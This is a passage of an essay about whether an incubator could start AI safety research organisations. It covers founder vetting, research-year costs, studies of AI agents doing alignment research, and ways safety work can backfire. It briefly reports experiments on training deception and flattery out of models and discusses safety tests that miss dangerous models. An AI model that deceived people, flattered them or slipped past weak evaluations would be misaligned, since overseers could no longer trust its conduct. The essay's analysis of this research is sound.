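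The 2026 round for philanthropic organisations is a closer parallel, because AIM didn't claim to have studied the ideas beforehand. Ambitious Impact's *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (2025) said AIM hoped to launch three to five organisations from about ten participants, for example to advise large donors or train grantmakers. Savoie would run small proof-of-concept tests over the following months, and AIM would settle the list of ideas shortly before the programme started. It would set a high bar for applicants' own ideas. The announcement contained no cost-effectiveness figures, but it mentioned earlier successes in educating funders, advising rich donors and reaching the public.

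Proof-of-concept tests would suit technical research very well. A few weeks of experiments can show that a method doesn't work, or that the effect it was meant to explain isn't there, and they cost much less than a seed grant. An incubator could pay for such tests before it offered anyone an idea, which would be more careful than the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project was with its 15 ideas. In philanthropy, a new adviser to donors can eventually count the dollars that moved to better charities. A successful research pilot shows that a method works on current models, but not how much that matters.

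### Counting research years

A funder can also estimate how many additional years of safety research a programme produces and what each year costs, without measuring the research's benefit. The calculation is simple enough to try on Catalyze's pilot.

Sixteen named founders came out of the programme, and participants thought on average that it had brought their plans forward by about 11 months. If that average applies to the founders, the programme produced almost 15 extra years of work. If it spent roughly the $130,000 that Catalyze had raised by the middle of 2024, each extra year cost about $9,000.

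Some of those years were spent on work involving mouse brains and legal protection for insiders. Counting only the five founders of the three organisations that clearly planned technical safety research gives 4.6 years at about $28,000 each. Adding the four founders of the partly relevant organisations at half weight gives 6.4 years at about $20,000 each. If participants overestimated the effect by a factor of two, all these costs double.

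That is still less than the $100,000 to $300,000 a year that Marius Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer each person in a new group, but the two figures measure different things. Catalyze's money brought the work forward, and somebody else still has to pay the founders while they do it. The calculation also assumes that the founders would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety in those 11 months, and that starting earlier adds a year of research instead of just moving it. The second assumption is easier to defend if you expect very powerful AI soon, because research done later may then come too late.

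The most doubtful assumption is that one research year is worth about as much as another. If the value of research organisations varies a hundredfold, as Catalyze's critic thought, the quality of a founder's idea matters more than everything else in the calculation. Research years are useful for comparing programmes that train similar people for similar work, such as two fellowships for junior researchers. They don't help an incubator decide which organisation to start, because a year counts the same at any organisation.

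AI agents also make the unit harder to define. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $300,000 for a person and about $8,000 for an agent.

### Research with fast answers

Chen and colleagues' study is the best recent evidence that some alignment research can be measured quickly. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and inventing facts. For each, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the fault out of a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score, and tried again.

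The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed. A model that starts at 40% on a test and reaches 70% has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results so that a method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

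According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, in most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in fees, excluding computing for the training itself. One could calculate each method's cost per percentage point of gap closed and rank the methods, much as CE ranks charities.

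The agents' advantage over people is smaller than it first looks. The researchers gave 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents' best methods with 20% for the people, which is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human one by only 20%. The people also had one attempt, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150, which would favour the agents even if their methods were no better.

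Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work through a fellowship at Anthropic, which sells the model that did the research. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and that their checks would have missed damage to abilities they didn't measure. They first called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", describes the work better.

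Even this work has no equivalent of the DALY, which lets a health charity compare a year of life lost to malaria with one lost to depression. The scores rank methods within a problem, but an incubator has to choose between problems, and nobody can say whether closing half the gap on deception is better than closing three-quarters of it on privacy.

The research that is easiest to measure may also be where new organisations are needed least. An idea-first incubator looking for evidence like CE's would favour problems with good public tests, which are the problems that AI companies can now hand to agents. Human ideas didn't help the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where 30 runs that started from a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

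*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so results can look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. If this is right, expert opinion is a poor substitute for a trial in the areas where an incubator would have to rely on it.

Building tests is more promising. Anthropic's researchers concluded from an earlier experiment with AI agents that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and trying out ideas to designing good evaluations. An incubator's staff could list the failures that have no good test and look for founders to build them. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test didn't produce improvements that carried over to others, so the staff could judge a new test by whether adding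 it to the existing ones makes models behave better in situations nobody trained them for. A researcher could measure that in days. This would work only for failures that somebody has already seen, so funders would still have to support the forecaster without such evidence.

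## Who can found a research organisation, and how many such people there are

An incubator that can't rank research ideas in advance has to rely on its founders to choose good ideas and to keep choosing well as results come in. CE has selected more founders than any AI safety programme and has strong views about what makes a good founder. But it formed those views from its work with charities, and its view that expertise hardly matters is the least likely to hold for research.

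### Why CE prefers entrepreneurs

*CE: Who underrates their likelihood of success*, a 2022 post by Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) urging hesitant people to apply, reported that experts in a charity's field did no better overall than newcomers who were entrepreneurial or unusually focused on impact. CE staff found no significant correlation between a founder's age or experience and how well the charity did. Founders who came from other careers said they used what they had learned in the programme, or while running the charity, much more often than what they knew before. CE also claimed that someone who runs a charity for three years will be better at it than someone who spends two years in consultancy and then runs one for a year.

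Readers asked for the data, which CE hadn't yet compiled in a form it could share. One pointed out that people who start early may be more able. CE can also only compare people it admitted. An applicant without relevant experience presumably has to be outstanding in some other way to get in, so experts and newcomers could do equally well in the programme even if experience helps.

The finding is still believable for the charities CE starts. Their work, such as improving shrimp welfare on Vietnamese farms, is so specific that hardly anyone has done it before. More importantly, CE has done most of the research before the founders arrive, so Savoie can prefer entrepreneurs to researchers. Founders who are unsure what a trial of kangaroo care found can read CE's report or ask the person who wrote it.

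Every few weeks, the founders of a research group have to decide for themselves whether to believe a surprising result, which experiment would settle a question, and whether a line of work is worth another month. An incubator's staff can't make these decisions beforehand, because the decisions depend on results that don't exist yet.

Some habits that Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) warns against are useful in research. CE's *Who Is a Good Fit for a Career in Nonprofit Entrepreneurship?* lists perfectionism as an obstacle, and says that people from universities, where one problem can take months or years, may find it hard to decide quickly on partial information. It also suggests that people who stick to a single domain may be better off in a specialised job than as founders. This is good advice for someone setting up hospital wards, but a research agenda is a single problem that takes years,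 and a group that stops checking when it is 80% sure will publish mistakes. Savoie said that academics had "categorically struggled" in the programme, but it asked them to stop doing what they were good at.

CE's comparison with consultancy doesn't carry over either. Two years in consultancy teach little about running a vaccination charity, but someone who spends the same time in a laboratory under a good research lead learns most of what the founder of a research group needs to know.

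Two disappointments led Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) to open a separate route for specialists. In 2022 its researchers first recommended a charity to improve foreign aid, but the resulting Center for Effective Aid Policy closed in 2024. Its founders were outsiders with no existing relationships inside the aid agencies, and they found it very hard to persuade anyone. CE also offered the salt charity to five cohorts in a row without finding the right founders. It therefore looked for people who had spent years in aid agencies or health ministries, and who would know from the first day which charity they were there to start.

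### Who started the existing organisations

The founders of six well-known organisations that do technical AI safety research had the following backgrounds.

| Organisation | Research background | Experience of business or of running things |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn had nearly finished a PhD in machine learning | A separate chief operating officer from the start |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group | Shlegeris had been an engineer at a start-up |
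| METR | Beth Barnes had done alignment research at OpenAI | She built the team inside another non-profit before it became independent |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave had done a PhD on AI at Berkeley | Co-founder Karl Berzins ran operations |
| Goodfire | Tom McGrath had studied the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam came from a recruiting start-up that Ho had co-founded |
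| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann a research scientist at MIT | Steinhardt led a university research group |

All six organisations had a founder with serious research experience. Goodfire, the most commercial of them, is the only one with a founder who had already started a company of any size. So research skill looks close to essential and entrepreneurial experience looks helpful at most, which is nearly the reverse of what Savoie found at CE.

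The list covers only organisations that succeeded, so it can't show how many researchers founded groups that failed. Funders in the field also prefer to back researchers, so a brilliant organiser with no publications may never have had the chance to found a group. But if generalists could do this well, there would probably be a known example by now.

Apollo is the clearest contrast with a CE charity. Hobbhahn co-founded it in May 2023, and his CV from that period lists one earlier job, a part-time fellowship at Epoch, which studies trends in AI. The fellowship had ended the month before. Before founding Apollo, he had spent about eight years studying computer science, cognitive science and machine learning at the University of Tübingen, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Apollo now works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, although academics like him are expected to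 struggle as founders.

Apollo Research introduced itself with a starting team of eight, mostly researchers and engineers. It called this unusually large but expected it to work, because many of them had worked together before and all of them agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. CE spends eight weeks trying to give two people a working relationship and a plan, both of which Apollo's founders had before they began. An incubator that wanted to produce more organisations like Apollo might do better to look for groups of colleagues who already work well together, which is roughly what BlueDot decided after its first round.

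### One researcher and one entrepreneur

Catalyze addressed this by pairing a researcher with an entrepreneur. The idea is reasonable and has some support in the table, where Apollo, FAR.AI and Goodfire all divided the work roughly this way. CE also wants co-founders to complement each other, with one perhaps better at numbers and the other better with people.

Two CE co-founders can usually check each other's work. Either can read the cost-effectiveness estimate and see that the charity has chosen the wrong district. An entrepreneur paired with a researcher can't tell whether an experiment was sensible to run, so the researcher's worst mistakes go unchallenged until a funder or reviewer notices them. The researcher is also harder to replace. If the entrepreneur leaves, the group can hire somebody else to handle money and recruitment, but it can't continue without the researcher.

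Pairing also only partly solves the shortage of founders, because each organisation still needs one person who can lead research, though that person no longer has to be good at management too. If only one capable research lead in five is also a capable manager, good pairing could allow up to five times as many organisations. That gain depends on the pairs lasting, and most of the organisations from Catalyze's pilot listed only one founder.

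Apollo has a less ambitious arrangement, in which the researcher is in charge and a chief operating officer (COO) runs everything else. It still works this way, with Hobbhahn as chief executive, Chris Akin as COO and a separate head of research. An incubator could copy this by recruiting good operations people and introducing them to research founders as first employees on trial, since a bad match with an employee is a much smaller problem than a bad match with a co-founder.

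CE may soon have better evidence if it paired any specialists with generalists in the cohort that started in September 2026. Those would be policy specialists, not AI researchers, but the pairs would have the same imbalance in expertise as an AI researcher paired with a generalist.

### What a correlation of 0.7 would buy

Joey Savoie thinks CE can identify good founders in advance, based on a correlation of about 0.7 between its vetting scores and how charities are doing two years later, where 0 would mean the scores had no predictive value and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

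Suppose that scores and results both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The top fifth of applicants by score then average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean score. Their expected results are above the mean by 1.4 standard deviations times the correlation between scores and results, which is 0.98 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.7 and 0.28 if it is 0.2.

That understates what good vetting is worth, because a few charities do much more good than the rest. A common model assumes that the logarithm of a charity's impact follows a bell curve. Here the curve is wide enough that the best fifth of founders produce 56% of all impact, which fits Savoie's remark that they produce a majority. The model then gives these results for an incubator that takes the top fifth by score.

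| Correlation | Average result, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that a chosen founder is really in the best fifth | Share of all impact from the chosen fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 28% | 26% |
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 20% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.7, vetting more than doubles the impact per founder compared with a lottery, while with a correlation of 0.2 it adds about 30%. If CE's figure is right, its tests may add more impact than all of its training.

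There is good reason to doubt the figure, both because CE judged the results itself and because the number of charities is small. CE had started 27 by late 2023, and fewer than 27 had been running for two years when Savoie's colleague gave the figure. Even with all 27, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.44 to 0.85.

CE has also said that it changes its selection process every year, partly according to which steps and questions correlated with the charities that people went on to found. This is a sensible way to improve a test, but checking the test against the same charities makes it look more accurate than it is. With enough questions and only two dozen charities, some questions will by chance appear to predict success. A fair check would be to keep the questions fixed, score a new cohort and wait two years.

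Scores on the different parts of Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) selection test don't correlate especially well. In an early round, CE had 145 applicants and accepted 17, of whom 13 took part. Scores on the two interviews had a correlation of 0.62, and scores on the two written tasks 0.33, but the correlation between the interviews and the tasks was only about 0.2. CE attributed this to the interviews and tasks measuring different abilities, as it had intended. That may be true, but noisy results from the written tasks would produce the same pattern.

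The correlation between founders' scores and their results would probably be lower for research organisations than for CE's charities, whatever its true value at CE. CE's charities all start from ideas that have passed the same filter, so most of the remaining variation in their results comes from how well the founders carry them out. In research, the quality of the idea also varies a lot. If it adds as much variance to the results as everything else combined, and the tests can't detect it, the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.5 (0.7 divided by the square root of 2), and the top fifth of founders by test score average only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in results.

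An AI safety incubator could try to test for good ideas too, but CE has little experience of this. Of about 20 people admitted each year, Charity Entrepreneurship reckons that two bring their own idea, which they have one page to defend. It concludes that getting in is about ten times harder for them. (That would follow only if as many people applied with an idea as without one.)

Researchers do have one advantage as applicants: funders can read their papers and code, and former supervisors have watched them work for months. A banker who has never run a charity can be judged only on tests and interviews. Funders already use this kind of evidence about researchers. On Manifund's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a fundraising page for Apollo, one donor wrote that they had mentored Hobbhahn and trusted him to understand what the agenda needed. The donor had also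 met Apollo's Lee Sharkey and felt similarly about him. The donor's main worry was that Apollo might be growing too fast.

A recommendation like that is better evidence than an afternoon's test task, but only people with the right mentors can get one. It is also better evidence of research ability than of management ability. A commenter on Savoie's advice to incubators suggested testing management with a month-long trial project, which would suit most researchers well enough if somebody paid for the month.

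The quality of vetting also affects how large a programme should be. Some people argue that a few researchers do most of the important work, and that those few already have jobs. Hobbhahn replied in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that it's hard to tell in advance who they will be, so funders should fund many people. He also thought that even the best people achieve more with a team. Savoie thinks he can identify the best founders in advance, so he concludes that an incubator should take only a few.

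Both are right given how well they believe vetting predicts results. In the model above, an incubator that takes everyone instead of the top fifth spends five times as much. It gets 2.3 times the impact if its vetting has a correlation of 0.7 with results, and 3.8 times if the correlation is 0.2. A new AI safety incubator with untested vetting therefore has more reason than CE to take a larger cohort, as long as the consequences of failure are small.

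### People to hire and people to lead

Most of the evidence that AI safety has unused talent concerns potential employees. Hobbhahn's estimate of 2 to 20 suitable people for every place counts those who could contribute to someone else's project. One possible reason he gave for there being so few organisations was that people who can both build an organisation and steer a good agenda "may just be fairly rare".

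Some of the people he described replied in the comments on his post. One was a machine-learning engineer who had led a team and spent about $10,000 a week on training models. After a year and a half of independent alignment research and rejections from many alignment groups, he wanted colleagues and said he had enough ideas to keep a handful of employees busy. He later added that the post had led to a good job. Another had studied the inner workings of models full time for about four months and wanted to start a laboratory, but incubators and investors had turned him down. He thought a co-founder would have helped his applications.

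The engineer would probably have been a plausible founder, but he took a job as soon as he found one. This is probably common. The people best qualified to start a research group are also the first people growing organisations hire, so the pool of founders shrinks whenever hiring improves.

CE's experience suggests that far fewer people are suited to founding a charity than apply to do so. In 2022 it received roughly 3,000 applications for some 20 places and considered about 300 of them relevant, but it was still short of founders. It extended the deadline because it feared that charities working on tobacco taxes and fish welfare wouldn't get started, and it had been trying for years to launch one for women who had recently given birth.

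Nobody has counted the potential founders in AI safety, so any estimate is rough. Hobbhahn thought that 100 to 500 people worked on alignment full time in 2023. With Ryan Kidd's figure of 25% annual growth, that would be about 200 to 1,000 in 2026. Savoie guesses that fewer than 5% of people suit founding a non-profit. If that holds for AI safety researchers, at most 10 to 50 of them would be suitable founders, and some of those will be too junior to lead a project. The field's growth would add perhaps 2 to 12 more each year.

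This estimate multiplies three guesses, and AI safety researchers may be more or less entrepreneurial than most people. However, Catalyze's pilot gives a similar answer, since about 2.5% of its applicants founded organisations that clearly planned technical safety research. If these numbers are even roughly right, an incubator for technical research should plan for a handful of new groups a year. By 2023, CE was starting about ten charities a year from a far larger pool.

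Experienced people from outside the field could change this. Any count of the field leaves out the technology-company staff whom Hobbhahn hoped to attract, as well as most of the people finishing fellowships in 2026, though few of these fellows are ready to lead anything. Savoie said that CE comes late in a person's development, rather like a PhD programme, and suits people who have already worked on doing good for a long time. AI safety now has plenty of programmes for beginners but much less for somebody with three years' experience who might be ready to lead.

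Some of the most likely founders stay in their current jobs because of pay. Apollo said in 2023 that its salaries were below competitive levels and that it hoped to raise them. CE lets charities set their own salaries and tells applicants not to expect corporate pay. A founder who leaves a leading AI company gives up much more pay than a business analyst who leaves the health service.

Savoie thought the choice between founding a charity and keeping a well-paid job and donating became unclear for people who could give $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Most junior researchers couldn't give that much, but many senior ones at AI companies could. By Savoie's rule, some of the people best qualified to found a safety laboratory would do about as much good by funding someone else's.

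Unlike donors in global health, though, these people also have the scarce skills. A $300,000 donation can pay for one to three people on Hobbhahn's starter package, but those people still need a research lead, and the donor may be one of the few who could do that job. By that reasoning, the donation would have to be larger to do more good than founding an organisation.

### What the next twenty founders add

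Savoie's best argument against larger cohorts is an example in which CE goes from 30 founders a year to 50 and its impact rises by only 20%. The 20 extra founders each add 1% of the original impact on average, about 30% of the 3.3% that each of the first 30 contributes.

Savoie also assumed that the 20 newcomers would be as good as the weaker 20 of the original 30. He called this assumption generous, because in CE's records the next applicants down are usually weaker. Under his assumption, the weaker 20 must have produced 20 points, or 1 each, and the top ten the other 80, or 8 each.

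Each added founder costs as much to train and fund as any other, so each unit of extra impact costs 3.3 times the average. Adding founders could still be worthwhile. If CE's average charity did ten times as much good per dollar as a donor's next best option, the additional charities would still do about three times as much. The calculation leaves out the competition for money, staff and mentors that worries Savoie.

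It also leaves out what would have happened without the programme. The most able founders are the most likely to start something anyway. Suppose the top ten would have achieved three-quarters of their impact without CE, and the other 20 would never have founded a charity. CE then adds 40 points, 20 through the top ten and 20 through the rest. Another 20 founders like the second group would add 20 points. Increasing the number of founders by two-thirds would therefore raise CE's contribution by half instead of a fifth, which is a respectable return.

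Able AI safety researchers do start organisations without an incubator, as all six in the table did. If a programme mostly helps people who would have managed anyway, its contribution comes from the less able founders it supports, and Savoie's case for tiny cohorts is weaker. But in research, even those founders need an excellent understanding of the subject.

### What AI agents change

When Apollo started, it thought its agenda was short of engineering and hands-on research capacity rather than ideas. It needed another $1.4 million to get through its first year. A similar group today could hand much of the engineering and hands-on research to AI agents, so founders may need fewer employees, and perhaps less research skill of their own.

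*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had about six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

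One of the questions was close to safety research. It came from a group that included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the input data for a certain kind of model has drifted beyond what the model can handle.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers, with almost no help beyond a software fix, a one-day extension and a request to write more clearly. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted beforehand how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the papers were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, and one reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre, and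 hard to understand".

The agents began well, and both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own starting ideas. But an agent would then test an ambitious idea on a small, hand-picked set of data, get a poor result and abandon the idea for something duller. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper in which it argued that the detector couldn't exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unspent.

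The agents could call on AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft. But they gave fatal and trivial objections similar weight, so they added caveats when they should have started again.

A founder who can't judge research would be in much the same position. They could now get competent code, a literature review and a list of objections for about $1,000 a project, but still wouldn't know which objections mattered. So agents make research judgement more valuable in a founder, because the rest of the work has become cheap. They also weaken the case for a founder who is purely an entrepreneur, since research groups used to need one partly to hire and manage engineers.

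A founder with good research judgement and a few AI agents might do what took a team of five in 2023, so each group would need fewer employees. But agents wouldn't increase the number of people able to lead a group, which seems to be the tighter limit.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. It covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without people. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits the model's ability to do this kind of research. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found better data but made most of the same mistakes and used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

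A bigger limitation for the question of founders is that no human attempted the same task. A recent fellowship graduate with six days and the same budget might also have produced a paper that the original authors rejected. If so, the study shows how far beginners and agents are from leading research, but not which are closer. Models are also improving quickly, and the team plans to repeat the test with stronger ones.

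Their method would make a good entrance test for founders. An incubator could give each finalist an unpublished research question, a week and a budget for agents, and ask people who had already worked on the question to grade the result. Since the agents would do the coding, the grade would depend mainly on what the applicant chose to try and when they abandoned it. Model usage for twenty finalists would cost about $60,000 at the same allowance, plus processors and a week's pay for each finalist. Finding graders would be harder, because each review takes an expert days.

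## When the research itself may do harm

Savoie thinks charities waste money far more often than they hurt anyone, so he can treat a failed charity as an ordinary disappointment. The organisers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found that funders of work on AI and biology were more nervous. The organisers thought a bad project in these fields could do at least as much harm as a good one does good. Funders wanted more ambitious projects, but some hesitated to back a new organisation or an untested idea unless somebody supervised it.

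An AI safety incubator may therefore not know whether one of its organisations does good or harm on balance, a problem known as sign uncertainty. CE's researchers face milder uncertainty. Their estimate for the kiln charity is uncertain by a factor of about six, but the charity prevents some illness even at the low end of that range.

### How safety research can do harm

Safety research can do harm most directly through a capabilities externality, which means that it helps make AI more powerful as a side effect. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes two ways this happens. Research may make a system better at doing what its owner wants, which also makes it more useful to an owner with bad aims. Research may also require a system to gain some ability first. For example, a system that learns people's values by watching them has to become good at understanding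 people. Hobbhahn conceded in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that many agendas have some effect of this kind. Researchers who build AI agents to test them also learn how to build agents.

Whether the side effect outweighs the benefit of the research depends on unsettled questions that the essay lists, such as how hard it is to make AI safe, how much harm faster progress does, and how willing companies are to take risks. Careful readers can therefore disagree about whether a paper should have been published.

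False reassurance is harder to notice. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and will release it only if that chance falls below 5%. A new research group offers a test that supposedly catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The model passes, so the company puts the danger at about 1% and releases it. If the test really catches only 30% of dangerous models, the danger is still about 7%, and the company should have held the model back. A company that would have released the model anyway still gains a little from the test, because it stops three dangerous models in ten. A weak test therefore does harm when people rely on it, but an incubator that judges its organisations by whether AI companies use their work would count that test as a success.

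Organisations and their staff can also turn to building AI themselves, as both of the cases below show.

Another danger grows with the number of organisations, which an incubator tries to increase. Suppose ten groups independently discover a cheap way to strip the safeguards from AI models, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 40%, and with twenty groups it is 64%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement in the group because anyone can act alone.

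A commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued against starting more independent organisations, citing the curse, leaks of dangerous information, accidental capabilities research, mental health crises and conflicts between groups. The commenter wanted new teams to work inside established organisations, under their leadership and with limited access to sensitive findings. Fewer people would then decide alone, but this would also give up most of what Hobbhahn hoped to gain from new organisations.

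The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups with the same training and opinions will often make the same mistakes, so each extra group adds less risk than the calculation implies. There is also a simpler remedy than the commenter's. If all ten groups agreed to follow the majority verdict of five judges, each as likely to err as a group, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.1%. An incubator could arrange this fairly easily, since its founders already know one another, but they would have to keep the agreement after leaving.

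### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) justifies the grant mainly by the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious thought about future policy problems.

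The funder knew that most of OpenAI's work was already on making AI more capable. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good forecast. The funder also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. In a small field, the people who know enough to judge a project often know its staff very well, and an AI safety incubator would have the same problem.

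OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and became a leading developer of the technology the grant was meant to make safer. Hobbhahn listed the grant among the bets that had not turned out as hoped and thought it might explain why funders had become cautious.

*What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, includes the funder's side. One participant, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The participant thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have needed new investors sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. Other early donors might also have given more. As a board member, Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though the participant admitted that it is hard to show what difference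 any board member makes.

Someone else in the discussion replied that the grant could still have mattered, because research at the frontier depends partly on luck. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors, a laboratory with only $30 million has a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If it already has $100 million, another $30 million raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it can draw on $1 billion, the extra money makes almost no difference. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends largely on how much of that OpenAI could have collected. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, thought this model was wrong, because investors there had responded to a good story and to smaller milestones.

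The argument about money also leaves out a criticism that Hoffman (2017) made soon after the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He thought $30 million was too little to matter to OpenAI, and inferred that it was instead getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, the grant could have done harm through OpenAI's reputation, for instance by persuading cautious researchers that it was a good place to work. OpenAI's other donors could have supplied the money more easily than the endorsement.

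Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He also said OpenAI had done good things and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He called the question highly debatable, and it remains unresolved.

The best defence of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is that OpenAI would have existed anyway. An incubator couldn't use this defence, because its purpose is to start organisations that otherwise wouldn't exist. The more successful it is, the more responsibility it has for what they become.

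### Epoch and Mechanize

Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, kept its purpose, but some of its staff took up a different one. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, announced a start-up called Mechanize with Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, and Matthew Barnett, who had already left Epoch. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data with the aim of automating all work. It later concentrated on automating software engineering.

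Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Epoch had no part in the start-up but suffered for it. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) described fears that Mechanize would damage Epoch's reputation, and quoted an Epoch director's joke that the controversy was just what they wanted for their birthday.

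Chris Leong made the most careful criticism on the EA Forum. He wanted forecasting groups to employ people with varied opinions to counter bias, and he wanted other researchers to feel safe sharing information with them. He thought both depended on staff not using what they learn to cash in on the AI boom. He also thought Epoch would find it harder to raise money, since a funder worried about catastrophe now had to weigh the start-up against Epoch's good research. A commenter put Open Philanthropy's support for Epoch at $9 million.

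Barnett answered that speeding up AI is probably good because it would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, and he did not think it would predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. He also doubted that automating software engineering would set off a runaway acceleration in which AI rapidly improves itself. One commenter was inclined to doubt that Mechanize was the best thing its founders could do for the world, even for someone who shared their views. Another worried that optimists about AI can earn a lot of money as long as they don't change their minds.

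Leong's remedy was to consider what people might do after they leave, since they keep the skills and contacts a job gives them. Others objected that an organisation can't welcome many opinions and also guarantee that nobody will act on the ones it dislikes. If Epoch hired only people who expected powerful AI soon, its forecasts would repeat the beliefs it had hired for. That is a real problem, but Leong had not asked for agreement about when powerful AI would arrive. As another participant pointed out, someone can expect AI to develop slowly and still think it dangerous to speed it up.

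The case weakens Hobbhahn's argument that little would be lost if an organisation failed. He expected its staff to take their new skills to another safety group, and many would. But the same skills are worth more to a company building AI, where they could do harm. CE charities don't have this problem, because their former staff can't do much damage with what they know about an intervention like kangaroo care.

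An incubator would also have had trouble spotting the risk by testing applicants' values. Barnett openly defended Mechanize as good for humanity, so he might well have passed a test of whether he cared about doing good. Asking whether he thought faster AI progress was harmful would have been more useful, but a programme that rejected everyone who said no would lose some good researchers.

### How much harm a portfolio can absorb

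Suppose an incubator starts ten organisations. One does 100 units of good, six achieve nothing, and three do equal amounts of harm. The portfolio breaks even if each harmful organisation does about 33 units of harm, because together they cancel the one success. If the incubator closes harmful organisations early enough to prevent half the harm, the break-even point rises to about 67 units. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of safety organisations do harm or how much.

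| Harm from each of the three bad organisations | Total for all ten | Total if early closure stops half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +70 | +85 |
| 33 | about 0 | about +50 |
| 67 | about −100 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | −2,900 | −1,400 |

CE's charities belong at the top of the table or above it, because a failed one costs little more than its seed grant. It therefore makes sense to launch many organisations, keep the ones that succeed, and save money by closing the others early.

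The strategy fails if losses have no limit. In the last row, closing the three bad organisations in the example early prevents 1,500 units of harm, and closing nine would prevent 4,500, but the portfolio still loses heavily. Closing a group that has already published a dangerous method also can't undo the publication, and its staff will still know how to use the method.

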